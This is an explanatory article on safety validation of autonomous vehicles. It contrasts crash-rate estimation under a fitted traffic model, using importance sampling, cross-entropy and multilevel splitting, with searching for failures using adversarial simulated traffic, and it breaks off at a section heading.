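# Testing autonomous vehicles with adversarial traffic, compared with estimating crash rates from a fixed traffic model

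## What is being measured, and why crashes are hard to count

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle driven by software. The software uses data from cameras and other sensors to predict what nearby people will do, then steers and brakes accordingly. Companies test it on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody. In simulation, testers can fit a statistical model to ordinary traffic and estimate how often the vehicle would crash in it, or they can train the simulated traffic to make the vehicle crash and then study the crashes. Both methods produce recordings of simulated crashes, so they are easy to confuse. But a crash frequency and a collection of crashes are different kinds of evidence, and anyone deciding whether to release a vehicle needs to know which one they have.

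### The vehicle, its surroundings and a failure

The tested vehicle, often called the "ego vehicle" in research papers, is the autonomous vehicle, or only its driving software, whose safety is being assessed. Its environment is everything it encounters, including the road layout, weather, parked cars, other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. An episode is one run of the simulator, from an initial arrangement of vehicles to a stopping point, and might cover half a minute of motorway driving.

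The tester decides what counts as a failure. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as any violation of a stated safety property, for example that the test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. Checking that property requires observing the pedestrian as well as the car. Definitions differ between studies, which affects the failure rates they report. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) classifies each episode as a failure or not, and in its driving simulator a failure means hitting a wall. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) uses the shortest time-to-collision in each episode, roughly the seconds left before impact if nobody changes course, and counts the episode as dangerous when that time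 falls below a threshold. A threshold above zero includes near misses, so the resulting frequency is not strictly a crash rate.

Most work in this field uses black-box testing, in which the tester feeds inputs to the driving software and observes the outputs without using any knowledge of its internals. The alternative, white-box testing, includes formal verification, which can prove that a system never fails if someone can describe the system mathematically. Corso and colleagues note that such proofs scale badly and generally can't handle large neural networks. O'Kelly and colleagues raise a harder problem, that a proof needs a definition of correct driving. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it, whether that was correct depends on whom the manoeuvre endangered and on what exceptions the rule-writer thought of. Black-box tests also let outside bodies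 assess vehicles without access to a company's code. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue for such outside assessment in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. However, black-box testing can rarely prove a vehicle free of failures, because it covers only a sample of episodes and can miss failures outside that sample.

The simulated traffic also has to respond to the tested vehicle. If a simulator only replays cars along their recorded paths, a tested vehicle that brakes earlier than the original driver can be hit from behind by a car that cannot react, and that crash is not evidence about the vehicle's safety. In closed-loop simulation, every road user's next move depends on the current situation, including what the tested vehicle has just done. Liu and colleagues give two examples of behaviour that appears only in closed-loop simulation.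 A vehicle that brakes hard to avoid one collision may cause another behind it, and a vehicle that lingers in a neighbour's blind spot makes the neighbour more likely to cut in.

### The traffic model, and what it holds fixed

A closed-loop simulator needs a rule for how scenes begin and how other road users behave. A traffic model, usually written P0, provides this rule as a probability distribution, which researchers typically fit to recorded driving. O'Kelly and colleagues built theirs from highway recordings collected by the US Department of Transportation. They trained a set of neural networks to imitate the recorded drivers, fitted a distribution over the networks' parameters, and drew drivers from that distribution for each episode. A crash-rate estimate is then the estimated probability of a crash under P0, per episode or per mile. O'Kelly and colleagues state that this probability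 is meaningful only to the extent that P0 can be estimated.

Using the estimate to predict what will happen on the road also assumes that traffic is stationary, meaning that its statistics do not change over time, between places, or in response to the tested vehicle. Real traffic is not stationary. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes benchmark rates for human drivers in the cities it serves, ranging from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Rates also change within a year. According to the *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, deaths per 100 million miles rose from 0.99 in the first quarter of 2014 to 1.17 in the fourth. Crash rates don't directly measure how people drive, and uneven reporting may explain some of the gap between cities, but the traffic behind these rates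 is unlikely to be the same.

A modeller can account for some of this variation by having the model draw the city, season and hour at random, but cannot account for behaviour missing from the recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues note that the highway data they used contain nothing about how people act around autonomous vehicles.

### Does it fail, how does it most likely fail, and how often?

A tester with a simulator and a traffic model can ask three questions, each with its own name in the literature. Let x be everything the environment does during an episode, and let p(x) be its probability density under the traffic model.

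- Does any failure exist? The task is to find some x that makes the tested vehicle fail. Researchers call this falsification or failure search, and p(x) plays no part in it.
- Which failure is most likely? Here the task is to find, among all the x that end in failure, the one with the highest p(x).
- How often will failures occur? This calls for the total probability, under the traffic model, of all the x that end in failure.

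One example of a failure is enough to show that the system can fail. Black-box testing normally can't rule out failures with any finite number of runs, although Corso and colleagues observe that confidence grows as runs without a failure accumulate.

The most likely failure can account for very little of the total failure probability. Suppose a hypothetical vehicle crashes because it mishandles a ladder lying in the road once in ten million episodes. It also has a thousand other distinct weaknesses, each of which causes a crash once in a hundred million episodes. The ladder crash is ten times as likely as any other failure, but the total failure probability is about one in a hundred thousand. Finding and fixing the ladder crash is useful, but it lowers the crash rate by only about one percent.

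Search methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues that estimating the failure probability does all three jobs, since the estimator also finds failures and can rank them by likelihood. That is right as long as the estimator does find failures, but Uesato and colleagues showed that random testing can miss them entirely. One of their test systems, a simulated humanoid robot, fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluation of ten thousand episodes would most likely have recorded no falls. Conversely, a thousand crashes from a search that ignored p(x) do not, on their own, give a crash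 rate.

### The arithmetic of rarity

If a vehicle's true crash rate is F per mile and the miles are independent of one another, its chance of driving n miles without a crash is (1 − F)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence rules out every F for which that chance is below 5%. The boundary is where (1 − F)^n = 0.05, which gives F ≈ 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A million miles without a crash therefore show only that the crash rate is below about three per million miles, at 95% confidence. Koopman applies this rule to deaths in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* and finds that it takes about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show a rate of at most one per 100 million miles.

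Uesato and colleagues use a looser version, that a tester needs at least 1/F episodes to be confident of a failure rate below F. This is only a minimum, because a vehicle with a failure rate of exactly F would still complete 1/F episodes without a failure 37% of the time. The number of episodes needed also depends on the statistical bound. Corso and colleagues give one based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, in which the number of failure-free episodes needed grows with the square of 1/F. For a target of one failure in a million episodes, this bound requires about 1.8 trillion, compared with 3 million under the 3/n rule.

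The rule assumes that miles are independent, which is easy to overlook. A hundred laps of one empty street on one dry night are not a hundred independent miles, so the rule's bound for them is too optimistic.

A clean record only limits the rate from above. To estimate the rate, the simplest method is plain Monte Carlo sampling: draw N episodes from the traffic model, count the failures, and divide by N. If the true probability is p, the typical error of this estimate, as a fraction of p, is the square root of (1 − p)/(Np). For small p, getting that fraction down to e takes roughly

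N ≈ 1/(p e²)

episodes. With p at one in a million and e at 10%, N is 1/(0.000001 × 0.01), or 100 million. Those 100 million episodes will contain about 100 crashes, and the accuracy comes from the crashes; the other 99,999,900 episodes are just the cost of finding them. The 10% is also only one standard error. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% takes nearly four times as many episodes, about 384 million.

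If each episode covers 30 seconds of driving, 100 million episodes amount to 95 years of driving. The simulator that O'Kelly and colleagues built ran up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor. At that speed, a hundred processors would finish in about twelve days, which is practical for a company. If only one episode in a hundred million ended in a crash, though, the same machines would need more than three years, and the tester would have to start again for each new version of the software. Liu and colleagues call this problem the "curse of rarity". It gets worse as vehicles get safer, because halving the crash rate doubles the number of episodes needed.

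### How many miles would it take?

This discussion began with *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American policy institute RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive on real roads to demonstrate their safety. For comparison, they used the 2013 record of US human drivers, which was 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, which would cover about 22 million miles a year.

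| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| With no failures at all, that the rate is no higher than the human one (95% confidence) | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| The vehicle's rate to within 20%, if it equals the human one (95% confidence) | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
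| That the rate is below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The 275 million miles in the first row comes from the 3/n rule. The 8.8 billion comes from the plain-sampling formula with the extra factor for a 95% interval, and corresponds to waiting for 96 deaths. Smaller improvements take even more driving to detect. For a vehicle 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years.

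Kalra and Paddock regarded these figures as optimistic. The calculation treats the human rate as a known constant, but the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and many injuries and minor crashes go unreported. It also assumes that the vehicle has a single fixed failure rate throughout the test, which is unrealistic because developers keep changing the software. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation, though they doubted that even these would remove the uncertainty.

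Their imaginary hundred-car fleet is small by today's standards. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, and the total reached 271.3 million by the end of June. That one quarter added roughly twice what the imaginary fleet would cover in a year. This is enough driving to measure the rate of ordinary crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, found in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only the kinds of crash that people usually report to the police. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes,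 enough to estimate Waymo's rate to within about 25%, and the difference between Waymo and human drivers is much larger than that uncertainty.

Waymo's cars may well have a lower death rate than human drivers too, but a count of deaths cannot yet show it. NHTSA (2026) puts the US rate for 2025 at 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the RAND benchmark, so human drivers would average about three deaths over Waymo's total distance. With no deaths over that distance, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate would have been about equal to the human rate. In September 2025, however, according to tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car struck them. Kalra and Paddock's measure ignores fault, so this death counts. One death raises the 95% bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, or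 1.75 per 100 million miles, and any further death raises it again.

All of these miles were driven after release. Before a new version of the software carries passengers, testers have only simulation and limited road trials, and plain sampling in a simulator also takes a very large number of miles to produce enough crashes to count. Some researchers still estimate how often the vehicle crashes but sample the traffic model more efficiently, chiefly through importance sampling, which draws dangerous situations more often than they occur and then corrects the estimate for the oversampling. Others search for failures directly without estimating their frequency, often using adversarial agents, which are simulated road users trained with rewards for making the tested vehicle fail.

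## The case for estimating a crash rate under a fixed traffic model

If the simulated traffic may do anything that physics allows, some of it can always hit the tested vehicle, however well the vehicle drives. O'Kelly and colleagues conclude that demanding safety in every scenario is unreasonable. They instead ask how probable an accident is in ordinary traffic, an approach they call a risk-based framework.

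### Why ask for a probability?

O'Kelly and colleagues count every crash, regardless of who is at fault. Excluding crashes that are somebody else's fault would require defining fault, which they think is as hard as defining correct driving, because each combination of circumstances needs more rules and the rules can contradict one another. Crashes caused by drivers who swerve across three lanes are included, but such drivers are rare in the traffic model, so they add little to the total. The drawback is that the total doesn't separate crashes that better software would have avoided from crashes that nothing could have prevented.

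Researchers who favor estimating a crash rate also object that searching for failures regardless of their probability loses the link between a failure and its likelihood, which developers need to decide what to fix first. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), add that such searches often return exotic situations, because human drivers could physically do many things that would make the tested vehicle fail but that they almost never do. They would rather find more ordinary failures that happen more often. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2020), go further and call it trivial to show that failures exist when a vehicle drives in a city.

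Suppose a developer has five hundred recorded failures and time to fix twenty. The developer can group the failures by cause, use the traffic model to add up the probability of each group, and start with the most probable group. Without the model, the developer would have to guess where to start or rank the failures by how dramatic they look.

Probabilities also help testers compare software versions. The traditional method is a fixed list of test scenarios, but Norden and colleagues warn that developers who repeatedly run the same short list end up with software fitted to it. A traffic model supplies new episodes for every version while keeping their overall mix the same. The tester needs only one number from each run, a measure of how dangerous it was.

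### Fitting the traffic model

The simplest way to imitate recorded drivers is to train a neural network to predict each driver's next action from the current situation. This works poorly once the simulated car drifts into situations that are not in the recordings. O'Kelly and colleagues therefore used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks together. The generator controls the throttle and steering of a simulated car based on its speed, its position in the lane and the distances to nearby objects. The discriminator estimates the probability that a given pair of situation and action came from the recordings. The generator is rewarded for actions that the discriminator rates as real, while the discriminator is trained to distinguish recorded pairs from generated ones. Because the generator drives in simulation during training, its training also covers situations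 that are missing from the recordings. The method is called "adversarial" because the two networks compete, not because it rewards simulated drivers for causing crashes.

O'Kelly and colleagues then fitted a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to several such generators. It covers the 404 weights in the networks' last layer.

They learned the drivers' behaviour by imitation but assumed the distributions for how each episode begins. Cars start spread over a 40-metre stretch, up to 25 centimetres from the centre of their lanes, at 10 to 20 metres per second. These assumptions affect the final probability as much as the learned drivers do.

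Researchers are still working on this step. In *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2025) describe scenarios with a few parameters and use normalizing flows to fit the parameters' distribution. Normalizing flows are neural networks that transform a simple distribution into a complicated one whose probability densities can still be computed. They need more computing than the older kernel method, which places a small bump of probability on each recorded scenario, but they handle larger numbers of parameters better. Another problem is that ordinary recordings contain few dangerous events, so a model can reproduce everyday driving well and still get the frequency of those events wrong. Liu and colleagues address this by giving their simulated drivers human errors and adjusting the error rates until the mix of simulated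 crashes resembles real crash statistics.

### Defining danger

O'Kelly and colleagues measure the safety of episode x by its minimum time-to-collision, written f(x). At each moment the simulator casts rays outwards from the centre of the tested vehicle. It divides the distance to whatever each ray hits by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. The smallest value over all rays and all moments is f(x). The quantity to estimate is then

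p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ)

where X is an episode drawn at random from the traffic model and γ is the danger threshold, in seconds.

Time-to-collision measured from the centre of the car is still above zero at impact, because the other car has not reached the centre. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its front and rear are, so sideswipes produce smaller values than head-on or rear-end crashes. In the videos that O'Kelly and colleagues released, one crash has a minimum time-to-collision of 0.56 seconds, while an episode without a crash reached 0.23. The 0.14-second threshold used in their main tuning experiment therefore misses some crashes, and many of the events it catches are sideswipes.

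### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws episodes from a density q(x) in which danger is common, in place of the traffic model's density p(x). Let 1{f(x) ≤ γ} equal 1 for a dangerous episode and 0 otherwise. The probability p is the integral of 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p(x) over all episodes. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) does not change it:

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} · [p(x)/q(x)] · q(x) dx

The right-hand side is an average over episodes drawn from q. A tester can therefore estimate it by drawing N episodes from q, adding up the importance weights p(x)/q(x) of the dangerous ones, and dividing by N. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions, as long as q can produce every dangerous episode that the traffic model can.

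Suppose the car in front brakes violently in one episode in a thousand, and the tested vehicle crashes in 2% of those episodes and never in the others. Its crash probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 20 crashes per million episodes. In 10,000 episodes sampled directly from the traffic model, a tester would expect 0.2 crashes, and would see none about four times out of five.

If the tester now makes the car in front brake violently in half of the episodes, each of those episodes has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Among 10,000 episodes, about 5,000 involve violent braking and about 100 end in a crash. The estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 10,000, which is again 20 per million, with a standard error of about 10%. Plain sampling would need five million episodes to reach the same standard error.

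The method can also give a wrong estimate that looks reliable. Suppose the vehicle has a second weakness, unknown to the tester, that causes a crash in one of every 20,000 episodes without violent braking. The true probability is then about 70 per million. Only 5,000 of the tester's 10,000 episodes are without violent braking, so 78% of the time the second weakness causes no crash, and the estimate stays near 20 per million with the same small standard error. When one such crash does occur, it has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or nearly 2, and adds about 200 per million to the estimate. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but most estimates are far too low and a few are far too high.

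In theory, a perfect sampler would draw only dangerous episodes, in proportion to their probability under the traffic model. Its density would be p(x)/p for dangerous episodes and zero for all others. Every weight would then be p(x) divided by p(x)/p, which equals p, so a single episode would give the exact answer. But the tester can't write down this density without knowing p, the number the tester is trying to estimate.

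### The cross-entropy method

O'Kelly and colleagues approximate the perfect sampler in stages. They choose a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and look for the member closest to the perfect sampler. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In practice this means choosing the parameters that give dangerous episodes the highest average log-probability, with each episode counted according to its importance weight. Early on, hardly any episode is dangerous enough to learn from, so the method starts with the worst it has. In their tuning experiment each round went as follows:

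1. Draw 5,000 episodes from the current sampler and run them.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%, which is 50 episodes, even if none of them reaches the threshold γ.
3. Weight each by p(x)/q(x), so that the episodes most typical of ordinary traffic count for more.
4. Refit the sampler to a mixture of these weighted episodes (80%) and the old sampler (20%).

The next round starts from a more dangerous sampler, so its worst 1% of episodes are more dangerous than the last round's. After 100 rounds, O'Kelly and colleagues picked the sampler whose worst 1% had been the most dangerous and drew new episodes from it for the estimate.

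The sampler could shift the average of each of the 404 driver weights by at most 0.01, and could not change their spread. These limits keep the simulated drivers reasonably humanlike and the importance weights numerically stable, but they also restrict how far the sampler can move towards the dangerous episodes.

### What the I-80 experiment found

The test road was about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, where the highway recordings were made. The tested vehicle shared the road with five others. O'Kelly and colleagues tested two driving policies, which are rules that turn sensor data into steering and braking. One relied mainly on lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The other used rendered camera images to steer, which made its simulations about 15 times slower.

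For the lidar policy, they compared 100,000 weighted episodes with 100,000 plain ones and with a reference run of 1.3 million plain episodes. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous episodes per million, with standard errors.

| Episodes used for the estimate | Below 0.14 s | Below 0.15 s | Below 0.19 s | Below 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million plain | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
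| 100,000 weighted | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| 100,000 plain | 20 ± 14.1 | 100 ± 31.6 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |

The weighting helps more when the event is rarer. At 0.15 seconds the weighted estimate has about half the standard error of the plain one, so plain sampling would need over four times as many episodes to match it. At 0.20 seconds this advantage is gone. At 0.19 seconds the weighted estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the reference. This could be chance, or the sampler may have rarely generated some of the dangerous episodes, as in the braking example.

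This comparison leaves out the half a million simulations used to find the sampler, in a hundred rounds of 5,000 episodes. If the tester had spent all 600,000 simulations on plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.6 per million, roughly half that of the weighted estimate. For this policy, the cross-entropy method saved simulations only if someone reused the sampler.

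The result for the camera policy is better. O'Kelly and colleagues reused the settings they had tuned on the lidar policy, so training needed only 20 rounds of 1,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes each, the weighted estimate for events below 0.22 seconds was 58.7 ± 18.2 per million, and the plain one was 113 ± 46. The weighted standard error would still be less than half the plain one if the 20,000 training episodes were added to the plain budget. But all four weighted estimates for this policy were lower than the plain ones, and at the 0.24-second threshold the weighted estimate was less than half the plain one (190 against 432 per million). O'Kelly and colleagues report no larger plain run that could settle which is right.

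Across their experiments, the learned samplers produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as plain sampling. The surrounding cars started in positions that boxed the tested vehicle in, the cars behind it drove 20% faster, and the other drivers changed lanes and braked hard more often. O'Kelly and colleagues consider these episodes useful in themselves because each one comes with its probability under the traffic model and engineers can rank them. They expect the episodes to remain useful even where the traffic model is somewhat wrong, though the estimate of p would then be less accurate.

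### Testing a commercial system

Norden and colleagues applied the same framework to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from the American company Comma AI that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while a human supervises. By 2019, drivers had installed it in more than 4,500 cars and driven over 10 million miles with it. Norden and colleagues connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran ten-second episodes on a one-kilometre stretch of road with five other cars. They varied the other drivers, the rain, the clouds and the height of the sun.

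They replaced the cross-entropy method with adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose one episode in ten falls below a safety threshold, one in ten of those falls below a lower threshold, and so on for four levels. The final probability is then one in 10,000, but the tester never has to estimate a probability smaller than one in ten. At each level, the method discards the safest episodes, replaces them with copies of the more dangerous ones, and alters the copies at random. It accepts only alterations that keep the episodes distributed as the traffic model requires. The tester doesn't have to guess what the failures look like, whereas the cross-entropy method requires choosing a family of distributions in advance. Adaptive multilevel splitting can still miss a kind of failure if none of the starting episodes is close to it.

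Norden and colleagues counted an episode as a failure if the time-to-collision, measured between the edges of the cars, fell below 0.1 seconds. About one episode in 10,000 failed. Each episode covers about 200 metres (ten seconds at roughly 20 metres per second), so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles. Their reference run of about 160,000 plain episodes would contain only about 16 failures, so its estimate of the failure rate is uncertain by about a quarter.

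For events this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) by up to a factor of ten. Norden and colleagues then trained a normalizing flow on the failures that splitting had found and used it as an importance sampler, which reduced the variance by about a factor of 100. This comparison was stricter than the one in the I-80 experiment because they gave plain sampling extra episodes to match the computation used in the search. For events more common than about one in a thousand, plain sampling did better than splitting.

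The failures fell into four groups, split by whether there was low sun or rain and whether the cars were moving at similar or very different speeds. In one sunlight crash, glare blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software made poor use of that warning. It relied on a best estimate of the position that had shifted well forward, and accelerated into the car. Neither component had failed badly by itself, so separate tests of each could have missed the problem, which supports testing the whole vehicle as a black box.

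But the figure of one per 1,250 miles depends heavily on the weather model, which Norden and colleagues made up. In their model, rain falls in about 42% of episodes. They found that failures from rain were typically twice as likely as failures from direct sunlight, but testing the same software in Arizona's weather might well reverse the order. Their simulated OpenPilot also lacked a human supervisor and the radar that most cars running OpenPilot use, so the real system might have avoided some of these crashes.

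### Telling two systems apart

A multilevel splitting run treats an episode just above the current danger level in the same way as one far above it. Sinha and colleagues replaced the hard cut-off with a gradual penalty. Their method, neural bridge sampling, works through a series of distributions with densities proportional to

p(x) · exp(−β · max(f(x) − γ, 0))

When β is zero, the distribution is the ordinary traffic model. As β grows, safe episodes become less probable, until only failures are left. Because the penalty is smooth, the method can use the gradient of f to find small changes that make an episode more dangerous. If the simulator cannot supply gradients, they can come from a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to earlier runs. Normalizing flows then reshape neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more, which makes the ratio between them easier to measure. Multiplying these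 ratios gives the failure probability.

Sinha and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the number of simulations neural bridge sampling needs for a given accuracy grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure probability p, while the number for plain sampling grows with 1/p. If failures go from one in a hundred thousand to one in a billion, plain sampling needs 10,000 times as many simulations and neural bridge sampling only about three times as many. The proof assumes a very large number of samples and enough random alterations for them to spread out properly, which a tester can't easily confirm.

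An experiment with neural bridge sampling illustrates why average performance is a poor guide to safety. It compared two programs that drive a car in a simple racing game, AttentionAgentRacer and WorldModelRacer. Over two million runs, the first averaged 903 points and the second 899, a negligible difference because scores varied by nearly 50 points from run to run. But the chance of a disastrous score, 150 or below, was about 25 per million for the first and 9.5 per million for the second, so the program with the slightly higher average was more than twice as likely to fail badly. With an ordinary number of runs, neural bridge sampling could detect this difference in failure rates, but plain sampling could not.

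It was still imprecise, as the errors Sinha and colleagues report work out at typically 48% for one program and 35% for the other, compared with about 100% for plain sampling and slightly less for multilevel splitting. They also tested a controller for a toy car that other researchers had formally proved would succeed from any starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. When they added a tiny random starting speed, the controller failed 16 times in a million. Multilevel splitting did worse than plain sampling in this test because the failures occupied a thin, twisted region that random alterations rarely reached. None of these experiments involved road traffic.

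### Newer estimators

An episode's importance weight is the product of the ratios at each of its steps. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step of one episode and 1.1 at every step of another, their weights differ by a factor of about 500 million after 100 steps. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, or the sampler entirely misses the episodes that matter.

In *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) simulated a four-second lane change in which the only randomness was error in the tested vehicle's lidar readings, and estimated how often the vehicle would break various traffic rules. In 100,000 plain runs, it broke the safe-distance rule about 9.1 times in a thousand. A cross-entropy sampler built on a neural network estimated 7.1 times in a million, over a thousand times too low. For a rule against unnecessary braking, the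 sampler's estimate was wrong by a factor of more than a billion billion. For a third rule, about preserving the flow of traffic, the sampler produced more violations as training went on, but the estimated probability fell because the sampler had settled on a small set of very unlikely violations and was missing the common ones.

The proposed method was a form of multilevel splitting that restarts a dangerous run from the point where it first crossed the current danger level. It estimated a violation rate of 8.8 in a thousand for the safe-distance rule. For the rarest rule, which the vehicle broke 48 times in a million, it estimated about 350 in a million, seven times too high.

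In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer use a sampler that draws each disturbance based on the current situation, rather than laying out a whole episode in advance. It therefore learns a rule such as "if the pedestrian is ahead of the car, slow the pedestrian down". In a test with a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the true failure probability was 59 per million. With 50,000 episodes per trial, the new sampler's estimates averaged 2% too low. A cross-entropy sampler that did not take the situation into account averaged 22% too low, and plain sampling was off by 28% in a typical trial. The test had only one pedestrian and used a simple car-following rule in place of real driving software, but it is the closest of the newer tests to a real traffic conflict.

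The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the shape of the sampler. A common choice is a mixture of bell curves, each with its own correlations between all the variables. With 200 variables, each curve has about 20,000 correlations, far too many to learn from a few hundred dangerous episodes. Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, let each curve stretch in only eight directions. On four mathematical test problems with 40 to 200 variables, the cross-entropy method returned less than 1% of the true probability when it used ordinary curves, while its average error with the restricted curves was below 3%.

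The fifth problem, the most realistic of the five, was a simulated F-16 fighter jet with an automatic system for avoiding the ground. The restricted version used about 69,000 simulations, and its estimates were on average 49% too low. Plain sampling would have been the better choice, because with a true failure probability of about 600 per million, the same number of simulations would have given a typical error of around 15%.

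Two papers from 2026 extend the approach. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tests a simplified adaptive cruise control, in which a car has to brake behind another. Running ten times as many simulations cut the error by a factor of nearly ten with importance sampling, compared with about three with plain sampling. However, the failures were not very rare, occurring in 0.8% of starting conditions, and those conditions were drawn from a uniform distribution rather than from recorded traffic. Namkoong, one of O'Kelly's co-authors on the I-80 experiment, also co-wrote *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. Those events are unusual outputs of generative AI models, and nobody has yet shown that the technique works for traffic.

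*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review by researchers and industry practitioners, recommends subset simulation, a close relative of multilevel splitting, for estimating how often a black-box driving system fails in realistic traffic. The practitioners said they already use similar techniques in their own testing. They said the main limitation is the large number of variables in a traffic scenario, a problem that O'Kelly and colleagues left for future work in 2018.

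## The case for searching for failures with adversarial traffic

A crash-rate estimate adds up the probabilities of all episodes that end in a crash. If the traffic model gives an episode a probability of zero, that episode adds nothing to the total, however badly the tested vehicle would handle it. Importance sampling doesn't help, because the weight p(x)/q(x) is also zero. The estimate therefore covers only the dangers that the recordings contained or a modeller thought to add. Researchers train adversarial traffic to find the other dangers too, so that engineers can fix them before release.

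### What a fixed test leaves out

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios*, criticise what they call static evaluation, in which a tester draws traffic from a fixed distribution fitted to recorded driving. One of their complaints is that crashes are rare, so testing takes a long time. They cite a lane-change study in which importance sampling made evaluation 2,000 to 20,000 times faster. But no sampling method can restore a dangerous pattern that is missing from the recordings, so the result depends on whether the dataset is complete, which is very difficult to verify.

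Developers often build the driving software from the same kind of recordings. Software fitted to a dataset tends to do well in situations that resemble the dataset, so a test drawn from that dataset will mostly show good performance. Chen and colleagues expect such software to be overfitted, and therefore unpredictable in situations missing from the data.

A fixed test is also the same for every vehicle. Suppose one vehicle brakes late when a car cuts in from the left, and another hesitates when it merges. Both face the same mix of episodes, most of which involve neither weakness. An adversary trained against the late-braking vehicle would keep cutting in from the left. This criticism applies less to importance sampling, because the cross-entropy method shifts towards whatever is dangerous for the vehicle being tested. Chen and colleagues reply that the methods they reviewed mainly vary how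 an episode begins, not how the cars respond to one another afterwards. Later samplers choose each disturbance from the current situation, which weakens that part of the objection, but the dependence on the original data remains.

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System, which airliners carry to avoid mid-air collisions, satisfied the US aviation regulator's safety requirements before airlines adopted it widely. Later research found it highly unreliable in dense modern airspace, where it could bring aircraft into positions from which a collision was inevitable. Behzadan and Munir (2018) describe this case in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles*, and argue that tests with random or hand-written obstacles easily miss such positions, because where they occur depends on the particular system.

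A recorded failure is also useful without a probability. If a recording shows that a car ignores pedestrians until they step off the kerb, an engineer can make the software watch the pavement as well, without knowing how many people step off kerbs per million miles. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent*, takes this view of safety-critical software in general, saying that developers have to find as many failures as they can and then improve the algorithm. A team with more failures than it has time to fix must still choose between them, which is a reason to estimate their probabilities later, but not a reason to look only where the traffic model already puts some probability.

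### Traffic as a game

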